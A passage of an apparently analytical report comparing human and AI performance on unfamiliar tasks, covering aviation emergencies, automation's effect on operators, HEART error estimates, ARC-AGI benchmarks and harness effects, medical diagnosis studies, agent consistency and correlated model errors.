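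The NTSB then had airline captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same failure in a simulator. They could control the speed, direction, rate of descent or touchdown point separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. Landing at a chosen place and speed was "a highly random event". The investigators concluded that training could not teach airline crews to do it and that the damaged aircraft could not have landed successfully on a runway. They judged that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

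Within minutes, the crew found a way to steer an aircraft whose controls had stopped working, but the method was too slow and imprecise for landing. In the simulator trials, even pilots who knew exactly what had failed could not reliably land this way. The deaths are therefore poor evidence about how well the crew coped with novelty.

An accident database would show little of this. Flight 232 was an accident, and the NTSB traced it to weaknesses in United's inspections, which had failed to take account of human limitations and had missed a crack in the disk. The crew's performance is one of the most admired in aviation, but if the accident had happened between 2007 and 2016, Barshi's table could have included it among the 310 accidents involving human error.

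### Why one success proves little

Even so, one crew's success doesn't show how crews in general would do. If only one crew in twenty could bring an aircraft in that condition to an airport, a rescue would still happen occasionally, and people would remember it more than the failures. In 1985, the crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 also lost all hydraulic power and tried to steer with the engines. They kept it flying for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board.

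There were other such cases. According to NASA's *Simulator Evaluation of Simplified Propulsion-Only Emergency Flight Control Systems on Transport Aircraft*, most flights on which pilots had to use engine thrust to supplement or replace the normal controls ended in a crash, with more than 1,100 deaths in total. Other aircraft had lost their controls before 1989, but Flight 232 was unprecedented in the sense that nobody had a procedure for it.

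Some crews were lucky. In 2003, a missile hit a DHL cargo aircraft leaving Baghdad, and its pilots landed safely using only the throttles. Aviation Today (2004) called them lucky because their Airbus A300 responds unusually well to changes in thrust, and because they were flying in daylight and clear weather. The captain of flight 232 had almost 30,000 flying hours, but he also happened to have an instructor among his passengers.

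In a report for the FAA, *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) studied flight 232 and 13 other emergencies in which pilots prevented the worst outcome. Several of these cases also involved extra pilots. For example, five pilots were in the cockpit when an engine burst on Qantas flight 32 in 2010. They took about 50 minutes to work through the computer's messages, and one of them went into the cabin to look at the damage.

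Sarter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of skill these pilots showed. Some adapted an existing procedure. The captain of Southwest flight 1380, for example, descended more slowly than the checklist prescribed because the damaged aircraft was vibrating. Others invented a solution, as the crew of flight 232 did by steering with the engines. This is roughly the difference between handling a rare event and handling an unprecedented one.

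The 14 cases show that pilots can do both, but not how often they succeed. The researchers chose cases that ended well, just as accident files select for cases that ended badly. Sarter and colleagues also compare five accidents in which both engines failed, and the outcomes differed widely, partly because of what the crews did. To estimate a success rate, a researcher would have to collect every case of a given failure before looking at how each one ended.

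Engineers later automated the technique that the crew of flight 232 improvised. Burcham describes a NASA system in which a computer adjusts the engines to control the flight path. Test pilots used it to land an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, three times without the normal flight controls. The software can make the small, well-timed corrections that pilots find very hard. But its designers knew which failure it had to handle, so the landings aren't evidence that a machine would have thought of the method in 1989.

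### The cases that automation leaves to people

Besides leaving out successes, records of human failure are biased because people get an unusually difficult share of the cases when machines do part of a job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate, and has to take over when the automatic system can't handle a situation.

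This arrangement leaves the operator badly prepared for the difficult cases. Manual skills fade without practice, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator who takes over suddenly must also work out what the process has been doing for the past hour, perhaps while the situation is getting worse, whereas one who had been controlling it by hand would already know. Operators can't solve this by watching more closely, because even motivated people struggle to keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

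Automating routine work can distort people's failure rate by raising it sharply even when their skill hasn't changed. Suppose 1,000 situations arise in a year, and people make errors in 1% of the 950 routine ones and 20% of the 50 difficult ones. A person who handles all of them makes about 20 errors, a rate of about 2%. If a machine takes over the routine situations, the person still makes 10 errors in the 50 difficult ones, so the rate rises to 20%. Lack of practice could then raise it further.

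Air France 447 fits Bainbridge's description well. The autopilot disconnected, and two surprised pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little experience of doing.

The accidents that PARC/CAST reviewed also show the pattern. In more than half of them, investigators found that the pilots had been "out of the control loop" and unprepared to take over. Manual flying errors played a part in over 60%. The group selected these accidents partly because they involved automated flight systems, so the percentages don't apply to accidents in general. There is also little direct evidence that manual skills are declining. Almost every airline and manufacturer the group interviewed mentioned the possibility, but few could support it with data, because airlines seldom measure these skills. A 1995 study did find that pilots of more automated aircraft handled the controls differently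 from other pilots, particularly in abnormal situations.

PARC/CAST credits automated systems with improving safety. An airline can have fewer accidents overall while its pilots do worse in the few emergencies they still have to handle, so their worse performance doesn't show that the automation was a mistake.

The same distortion would affect a comparison with AI agents. Under Boris Tane's plan for on-call engineering, agents keep the routine faults and pass novel ones to engineers. After a year, the agents might have fixed 99% of their faults and the engineers only 60% of theirs. The agents would look far more capable, but the two rates would cover different kinds of faults. To compare them fairly, the company would have to give each group both routine and novel faults.

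The engineers' 60% underestimates what they could do with regular practice and a proper handover. But it is the right figure if the company wants to know whether a sleepy engineer can rescue a failing agent at four in the morning. Gorman's proposal to have people catch what automated checks miss relies on human performance under these conditions.

### Error probabilities for unfamiliar tasks

Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear plant or a railway estimate the probability of human error from the type of task and the conditions in which people do it, because they cannot wait for enough accidents to calculate a failure rate. One widely used method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the British human-factors specialist Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s.

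The assessor first picks a general type of task, which has a base error probability. The next step is to identify conditions that make errors more likely, such as time pressure. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, M, and the assessor judges how fully it applies on a scale from 0 to 1, called a. The estimated error probability is

P = base × [(M₁ − 1)a₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1)a₂ + 1] × …

with one bracket for each condition. A condition that is absent has a = 0, so its bracket equals 1 and changes nothing.

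Unfamiliarity has the largest multiplier in the original method, 17. Suppose that a technician has to return a system to its normal state by following a procedure, with some checking. The base probability for this is 0.003, or three errors in 1,000 attempts. If the situation is completely unfamiliar, a is 1 and the estimate is

0.003 × [(17 − 1) × 1 + 1] = 0.003 × 17 = 0.051

If the assessor judges that unfamiliarity applies only half as strongly, a is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.003 × 9, or 0.027. A severe shortage of time has a multiplier of 11. If both conditions apply in full, the estimate rises to 0.003 × 17 × 11, or about 0.56.

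HEART has a separate category for a totally unfamiliar task that someone performs at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences. Its base probability of error is 0.55, with a range from 0.35 to 0.97. An assessor who chooses this category should not also apply the multiplier of 17, because the base figure already includes the unfamiliarity. Multiplying 0.55 by 17 would give a probability above 9, which is impossible.

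SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for US nuclear regulators, gives a similar figure. It starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and multiplies it by 50 if no procedure is available, which gives 0.5. Both methods estimate that people fail about half the time in something close to an unprecedented event. Their agreement is not strong confirmation, because the developers of SPAR-H compared their figures with those of older methods, including HEART.

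The best-known test of HEART is a 1997 study by Barry Kirwan and colleagues. Thirty assessors used HEART or one of two other methods to estimate error probabilities that the researchers already knew from real data. Across the three methods, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true value, and 38% were within a factor of 3.

An estimate that is right to within a factor of 10 is accurate enough to tell a safe task from a very risky one, but much too imprecise for most comparisons between people and AI systems. If the estimated error rate is 0.051, the true rate could be anywhere from one error in 200 attempts to one in two. An AI system that failed 5% of the time might make anywhere from a tenth as many errors as people to ten times as many.

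The study also provides the least evidence about unprecedented tasks, because researchers know the true error rate only for tasks that people have performed many times. Williams took his multipliers from published research on human performance, which has the same limitation. HEART's multiplier of 17 covers infrequent situations as well as novel ones, so it applies equally to a rare event with a clear procedure and to an event that nobody has foreseen.

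Multiplying probabilities also works badly when the base rate is already high. In the stall experiment by Landman's team, the share of pilots who did not push the nose down first rose from 20% with warning to 70% without it, a factor of 3.5. Multiplying the 20% by 17 would have given an impossible 340%.

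## How do people and AI systems compare on the same unfamiliar tasks?

Researchers have compared people and AI systems by giving both the same unfamiliar tasks, using photographs, puzzles, newly invented video games and difficult medical cases. This is an alternative to relying on an error probability that may be off by a factor of 10, which is too imprecise to determine whether AI systems fail more often than people. But the test scores can be misleading, because people and machines rarely take a test under the same conditions.

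### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the material and another who knows it but fails because of nerves. Researchers who test language models usually watch for success without competence and neglect failure despite competence.

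The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) summarises his argument that a score may not reflect underlying ability if people and machines take the test in different ways. For example, an image classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of labels may label a patch of static as a robin, while a person can call it static. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou made people choose from labels too, the people picked the machine's answer more often than chance would predict.

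People can also get more help than models. They often receive instructions and practice questions before an experiment, while the model starts without preparation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Andrew Lampinen's 2024 study of this problem, which used sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. An earlier comparison had favoured people, who had practised the task. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did at least as well as people.

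The philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a different bias, anthropofabulation, which is the habit of comparing a machine's real performance with that of an imaginary human who is always attentive and rational. Gorman's reviewers, who recognise whatever is new, may be imaginary in this sense, since many radiologists overlooked the gorilla. The "humans also fail" reply is a useful correction when a critic makes this kind of comparison.

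Measuring real people avoids this bias, but researchers still have to decide which people to test and how. According to *H-ARC* (2024), a study of puzzle-solving by paid internet workers, the workers' average score would probably change with different pay, time pressure or recruitment. Whether any human can solve a problem is a more stable measure, but it is a much easier standard for humanity to meet.

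In 2025, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines, found widespread shortcomings, and published a checklist for improving them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, includes similar requirements. Under this standard, developers should state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's.

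A comparison can also measure either the score on the unfamiliar task or the drop in score from a familiar version to an unfamiliar one. As with the bridge players, the two measures can favour different sides.

### Photographs

The clearest early result on the drop in accuracy came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. By 2019, another group had built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The new photographs looked much like the old ones, but classifiers were less accurate on them.

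In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Vaishaal Shankar, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues tested whether people had the same difficulty. They trained five people on ImageNet's categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog. These people were as accurate on the new test set as on the original, while every model did worse on the new one.

People and models were closer in absolute accuracy, and the newest models matched the best of the five people across all categories. On the 590 object categories, however, people were 4 percentage points more accurate than the best model on the original set and 10 points more accurate on the new one. Testing only on the familiar photographs would have understated the human advantage on objects by more than half.

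In *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models on the same unusual images, which were sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs. The people gave 85,120 responses in total. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets of images.

This was a fair test only of recognition at a first glance. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, which resembles the single pass that a classifier makes through an image. They would probably have done better with longer to look. Some of the strongest models had also trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web, which must have included many sketches, so the test images were less novel to them. More training data can raise a model's score on unfamiliar images by making it better at generalizing or by making the images familiar,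 and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two.

### ARC-AGI-2 and its "100%" human score

To keep a test novel, its designers have to invent tasks that are not on the web. The engineer François Chollet attempted this in 2019 with a set of coloured-grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles requires only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

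In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) introduced harder puzzles that combine several rules. They tested 407 members of the public in person, paying each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each correct puzzle. The leading models of May 2025 scored 3% or less, while the public leaderboard listed the human score as 100%.

The human score of 100% means that at least two people solved each puzzle, or part of it, within two attempts. The designers had discarded puzzles that failed this condition, and no individual scored 100%. People succeeded in 62% of all attempts, including attempts at the discarded puzzles. For the final collection, Chollet and colleagues report averages of 66% and 75%, depending on whether they average over attempts or over puzzles.

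*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, argues that even these figures are too high for the semi-private puzzles that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, uses to score commercial models. On average, about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in that set. If nine people attempted each one, the human average is 4.8 / 9, or 53%. But the number of attempts is uncertain. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about 7.25 per grid, which would make the average 4.8 / 7.25, or 66%.

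The condition of two solvers also admits some puzzles that very few people can solve. Suppose only one person in nine could solve a certain puzzle. The probability that at least two out of nine testers solve it is

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.26

so about a quarter of such puzzles would pass. The same post points out that the payment scheme discouraged persistence, because someone with 90 minutes and $5 per solution earns more by skipping the hard ones.

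Models now score well above the average tester, whichever average is right. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. But it is no longer clear that the puzzles are new to them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the next test in the series, reports that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number-to-colour code without being given it, so the code must have been in its training data. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions.

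Special preparation can raise scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winning entry reached 91.25% on a fully private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Teams had spent the year building systems for this kind of puzzle, whereas the people in the conference room had seen a short tutorial on the controls.

### ARC-AGI-3

The newest test in the series comes closer to simulating an unprecedented event. It consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few possible actions, and must discover what the actions do and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

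To check for novelty, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. They also made the 110 private games unlike the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

People took the test at a centre in San Francisco, for about the same pay as before. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a strict limit of 30. Neither the people nor the models were told that this was an ARC test. The designers kept a game only if at least two of about ten people completed every level.

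"Humans can solve 100%" therefore means the same here as in the earlier test. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who played one public game completed it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. Across all the public games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

Lack of effort explains some of the failures. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far below the limit, so many players gave up early. The designers excluded people who rushed through games with hardly any engagement, but $5 is a weak reason to persist with a confusing puzzle. An engineer whose company's website is down would presumably keep trying for longer.

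The scoring rewards efficient learning. For each level, the designers rank the players who completed it by the number of actions they used, and take the median player as the baseline. A model that needs more actions than this player scores

(h / a)²

where h is the baseline number of actions and a is the model's. A model that takes twice as many actions as the median player gets 25% for the level, and later levels count for more.

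The baseline excludes players who never finished the level, so it is higher than an ordinary tester's performance. A score of 100% means matching a typical successful player throughout the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the players' records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model can therefore score far below 100% and still do better than most testers.

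In March 2026, all the leading models scored below 1%. OpenAI found that part of the reason was the harness, the software that connected the models to the games. It deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest moves once the record of a game grew too long. The model could see recent moves and its own brief notes, but had to work out the game again at every turn.

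OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise long records instead of cutting them. ARC Prize later began to report scores under both arrangements. These are the results for several models, as OpenAI, ARC Prize and Faisal give them:

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
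| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

The journalist Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that reports of the September result compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games, although Sol had used the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

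The headline is overstated, however. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, had the same kind of memory features on the public games, which are easier, and reached only 38.3%. The harness let Astra use an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol mostly lacked.

The harness with memory seems the fairer of the two for a comparison with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But a model that can preserve long written reasoning has something like a notepad, which the human testers did not have. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that a third arrangement, in which Astra could write and run its own programs, was not comparable with the human tests because it also gave the model an aid the testers lacked.

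With the memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its score of 62.7% with the standard harness was also above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, on games the designers consider harder. By the test's measure, AI systems went from performing very poorly to outperforming ordinary people in about six months.

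The score counts actions but ignores how long a model thinks between moves, while people had a time limit. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, plus the bonuses.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, as he had long said AI should. He added that nobody knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize makes a similar concession. The games have fixed rules, a definite way to win, and an easy first level that teaches the controls, whereas the crew of United 232 had no guarantee that a solution existed.

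Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising solutions, but it can still be trained on thousands of games of the same general kind. Human testers also have relevant experience, since many of them grew up with video games. The test therefore compares how much people and models can do with their prior experience, which is far larger for the models.

### Familiar problems with altered rules

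Researchers can also test generalization by changing the rules of a standard problem. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell did this in 2024 with letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?", where the answer is ijl. They gave people and models the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, where q might follow i. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse as the alphabet became less familiar.

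Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the altered puzzles also required a model to keep track of positions in a list to find the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, which language models of the time did badly. When a version of GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people did. Firestone's distinction applies here too, because the models' failure on the altered puzzles did not show that they could not identify the analogy.

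Thalmann and Schulz report that a neural network Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained specifically to combine familiar instructions in new ways sometimes generalized better than people. They also report that general models from the same period that handle both text and images did significantly worse than people on logical reasoning, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology.

All these results come from models several generations old, but they remain useful as examples of method because each study also tested people on the altered version. A drop in a model's score is hard to interpret without human scores for comparison.

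### Doctors and published hard cases

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) tested six models on 68 multiple-choice medical exam questions, but had no human controls. It replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", so a model could no longer succeed by recognising the usual answer, although the medical problem stayed the same. Accuracy fell for every model, by about 9 percentage points for the best and 38 for the worst.

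The result suggests that the models relied partly on familiar patterns. It doesn't show that doctors would have done better, since none took the altered exam. Exam candidates also learn to look for a plausible answer, and many would find it harder to rule out every option.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft study by Harsha Nori, Mayank Daswani and colleagues, tested doctors on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are instructive and often baffling. Participants began with a short summary and could ask questions or order tests, each at a price, before giving a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case responded to these requests.

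Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and arguing against the leading diagnosis. Using OpenAI's o3 model, it diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one experienced American and British doctors averaged 20% on a set of 56 recent cases and spent more on tests than MAI-DxO did. On its own, o3 diagnosed 79% correctly, so the main benefit of the panel was lower cost.

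One objection to the comparison is that Microsoft did not let the doctors use search engines, reference works or colleagues. Some restriction was reasonable, because a search could have turned up the published solution. But the doctors were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist, and each worked alone, while the system they were compared with imitates a panel of five.

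In an earlier experiment at Google, Daniel McDuff, Mike Schaekermann and colleagues gave 20 doctors cases from the same journal and asked them to list up to ten possible diagnoses for each. The lists included the right diagnosis in about a third of cases when the doctors worked without help, and in 44% when they used internet search and their usual resources. Google's language model, working alone, included it in 59%. References therefore closed part of the gap between the doctors and the model. The researchers did not test what a specialist or a group of colleagues would have added.

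Published puzzles also include no healthy patients, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues) partly avoids this problem by including records of ordinary emergency patients at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 identified the diagnosis more often than two experienced doctors who read the same records. Its lead was largest at the first stage, when the records contained the least information.

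Both sides in that study worked from notes that hospital staff had already written. Andrew Bean and colleagues removed this help in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They asked 1,298 members of the public to imagine having one of ten medical problems and to decide what was wrong and where to seek care. The language models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they were given the written scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked.

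The users often left out important details and sometimes did not follow the model's correct suggestion. The models were also older, but the gap between 95% and 35% is larger than most differences between competing systems, and testing on written cases would not have revealed it. A hospital that wants to delegate the first conversation with patients to an AI system should test the system on such conversations.

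### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI systems are sometimes compared with everyone who has ever worked on a problem. A famous open problem is unprecedented because no one has solved it, and people have had far more time to try than AI systems have, often many decades.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Faisal mentions one of the most famous results, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Before that, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, while still scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

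The same model was thus ahead of every human mathematician on one unfamiliar problem but behind the average member of the public on a set of simple games. The harness accounts for some of this difference, but the results also show that a score on one kind of unfamiliar task may predict little about scores on another.

Lists of solved problems leave out failures, which is the opposite of the bias in accident files. Nobody has counted how many times AI systems tried the other 68 problems and failed, or produced a flawed proof. This hardly matters to a mathematician, because a failed attempt uses only computing time, and experts or proof-checking software can reject a bad proof before anyone relies on it. An agent repairing a live service at night has no such protection, so its failure rate matters as much as its best result.

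### Judging research proposals

The results of some unfamiliar tasks can't be checked quickly. A research manager, for example, has to choose which of two proposals to fund before anyone knows how either will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this kind of judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts and 50% for guessing.

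With 92 pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the score was barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models have not improved on it. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 that same month.

The test favours the humans because it measures agreement with experts, who tend to agree with one another partly because they share training and intellectual fashions. A model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right. Tetlock's forecasters illustrate that experts in a field with slow feedback can be confident without being accurate. Only the later success or failure of the proposals could show whose judgement was better.

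But a laboratory that delegated these decisions to the model would have to accept choices that its own experts reject about half the time. It would need evidence that the model's choices were better than the experts', and *TASTE* provides none.

### Tasks on which AI fails no worse

The premise that AI systems fail no worse than people now holds for a fairly large class of unfamiliar tasks. In these tasks the rules stay fixed, the system can get the information it needs, and it or someone else can check whether an answer works. The leading models beat the average tester on new puzzles and games of this kind, and they have beaten the experts in mathematics. AI systems still failed worse than people on the games as recently as March 2026, so older examples of AI failing a puzzle that people find easy are weak evidence about current systems.

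For diagnosis, the premise holds in a narrower form. Models diagnose better than generalists who work alone from a written case, and probably better than generalists with a search engine. No result here compares models with the usual alternative for a baffling case, a specialist with colleagues, tests and time to see how the illness develops. For choosing between research proposals, the available evidence is against the premise.

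These tests also include nothing like the surprise stall in Casner's experiment. Someone who sits down to an ARC game knows from the start that the situation is new and that the task is to work it out. The Boeing 747 pilots had no such notice, and Tane's on-call agents would have none either. A perfect score on such games therefore does not measure how well a system would notice novelty unprompted.

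## Do people and AI systems fail in the same way?

The shared tests mostly count wrong answers, but the harm those answers do also depends on how many of them are caught in time. If two agents each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and people catch 90 of the first agent's errors but only 50 of the second's, five times as many get through from the second agent. Hospitals and airlines have had a long time to learn to catch human mistakes. An AI system that errs just as often as people could do more damage if its errors are of kinds that these institutions' safeguards miss.

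### Mistakes in unexpected places

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI errors stand out more for their weirdness than for their frequency or severity. People usually make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong, and may well admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more mistakes when tired or distracted. Institutions rely on these patterns to prevent mistakes. For example, casinos rotate their dealers, and surgical teams mark the limb they are about to operate on.

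By one account, language models make mistakes at seemingly random points across all topics, and their wrong answers sound as confident as their right ones. A model may correctly identify what makes a product profitable and then make a basic error about what money is.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that employers can deploy a weaker system with systematic failures more easily than a stronger one with unpredictable failures. For example, one agent might get 150 of 1,000 insurance claims wrong, all of them about flood damage, while another gets only 50 wrong, scattered at random. The insurer can send flood claims to a person and let the first agent handle the rest. With the second agent, somebody has to check all 1,000 claims to find the errors.

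There is evidence that language models are less like the second agent than Schneier and Sanders suggest. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates tasks by how much of each ability they require, measures how well a model performs at each level, and uses the resulting profile to predict which individual tasks the model will get right. Its predictions are more accurate than those of rival methods, especially on new kinds of task. No such method would work if errors came at random. But a claims manager who has only supervised people would not know the model's profile, and would still find many of its errors surprising.

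People also make stranger mistakes than the essay suggests. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes and asked them to choose between two words to complete each one. In one scene, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models did well on this, but both often chose the wrong word when the soup was on the table instead, although only one word in the scene had changed. Overall, people chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

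Carelessness doesn't explain these errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later repeated the items that each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes and even gave reasons for them.

Some stronger models did better than people on this test (90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2), but their responses resembled people's less closely. Machine errors may therefore be most like human errors in models that do no better than people. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the people working with it could still be unprepared for them.

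### The same task several times

A manager who has seen an agent complete a task would like to know whether it will complete the same task tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this by running 15 models five times on each task. They define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the proportion of runs in which the agent succeeded. A task that the agent always or never completes scores 1, and one that it completes in four runs out of five scores 0.36. They conclude that consistency is low for all the models and has improved little in two years of releases, even as accuracy has risen.

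The individual figures look better than that conclusion suggests. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench*, a page of the project's online results, reports that GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3% of attempts on 26 airline customer-service tasks and scored 0.795 for outcome consistency. If its chance of success had been 60.3% on every task, its expected consistency score would have been about 0.23. GPT-5.2 must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and failed others almost every time. An agent would score roughly 0.795 if a third of the tasks turned out differently in one run out of five, which is a lot of variation for an airline but far from random.

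A high consistency score also doesn't mean that an agent performs well. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench* reports a similar consistency of 0.761 for this much older model on the same tasks, but an accuracy of 20.5%, so the model was mostly consistent in failing.

Other 2026 experiments show how much the answer depends on the agent and the task. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on ordinary desktop jobs such as editing a spreadsheet. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, for coding work, so that any instability would be visible. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gave agents much less familiar tasks. It generates simulated systems, such as an ecosystem with hidden resources, from equations that are almost never a known scientific law. The agent has to choose experiments within a budget, work out the equations, and predict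 what the system will do in untested conditions.

| Agent and tasks | Runs of each task | Succeeded every time | Failed every time | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 desktop tasks | 5 | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| GLM-5.1, 32 coding scenarios | 5 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 20 simulated systems | 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 20 simulated systems | 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 simulated systems | 3 | 10 | 58 | 12 |

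GPT-6 Astra gave the same result every time on 48 of the 50 desktop tasks, but on only 12 of the 20 unfamiliar simulated systems. An employer who had tested it only on routine work would have overestimated how consistently it handles new work. Difficulty explains part of this, because results can vary most when an agent succeeds about half the time. Gemini was more consistent than Astra on the simulated systems mainly because it failed most of them in every run.

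Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents coped well with technical faults but did worse when the same request was reworded. Schneier and Sanders point out that people are sensitive to wording too, for example when they answer opinion polls.

It is hard to say whether people are more consistent than this in unfamiliar situations. A researcher can erase a model's record of its first attempt and rerun the task as if it were new, but a pilot who has been through one surprise stall is likely to expect another. The closest human figure here comes from Studdiford and Lupyan, who found a correlation of 0.60 between people's accuracy on the first and second showing of an item. This suggests moderate consistency, but on questions far simpler than an agent's job.

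### Mistakes that models share

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to read from new scanners whose images contain a harmless shadow that nobody has seen before. If its radiologists each misread one scan in ten, independently of one another, they will make about 100 errors. If a second radiologist independently reads every scan, about 10 errors will remain, on the scans that both readers misread.

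Now suppose the hospital uses copies of one model instead, and there is a 10% chance that the model mistakes the shadow for disease. The copies will misread either all 1,000 scans or none. The expected number of errors is still 100, but a second copy would not catch any of them because it would interpret the shadow the same way.

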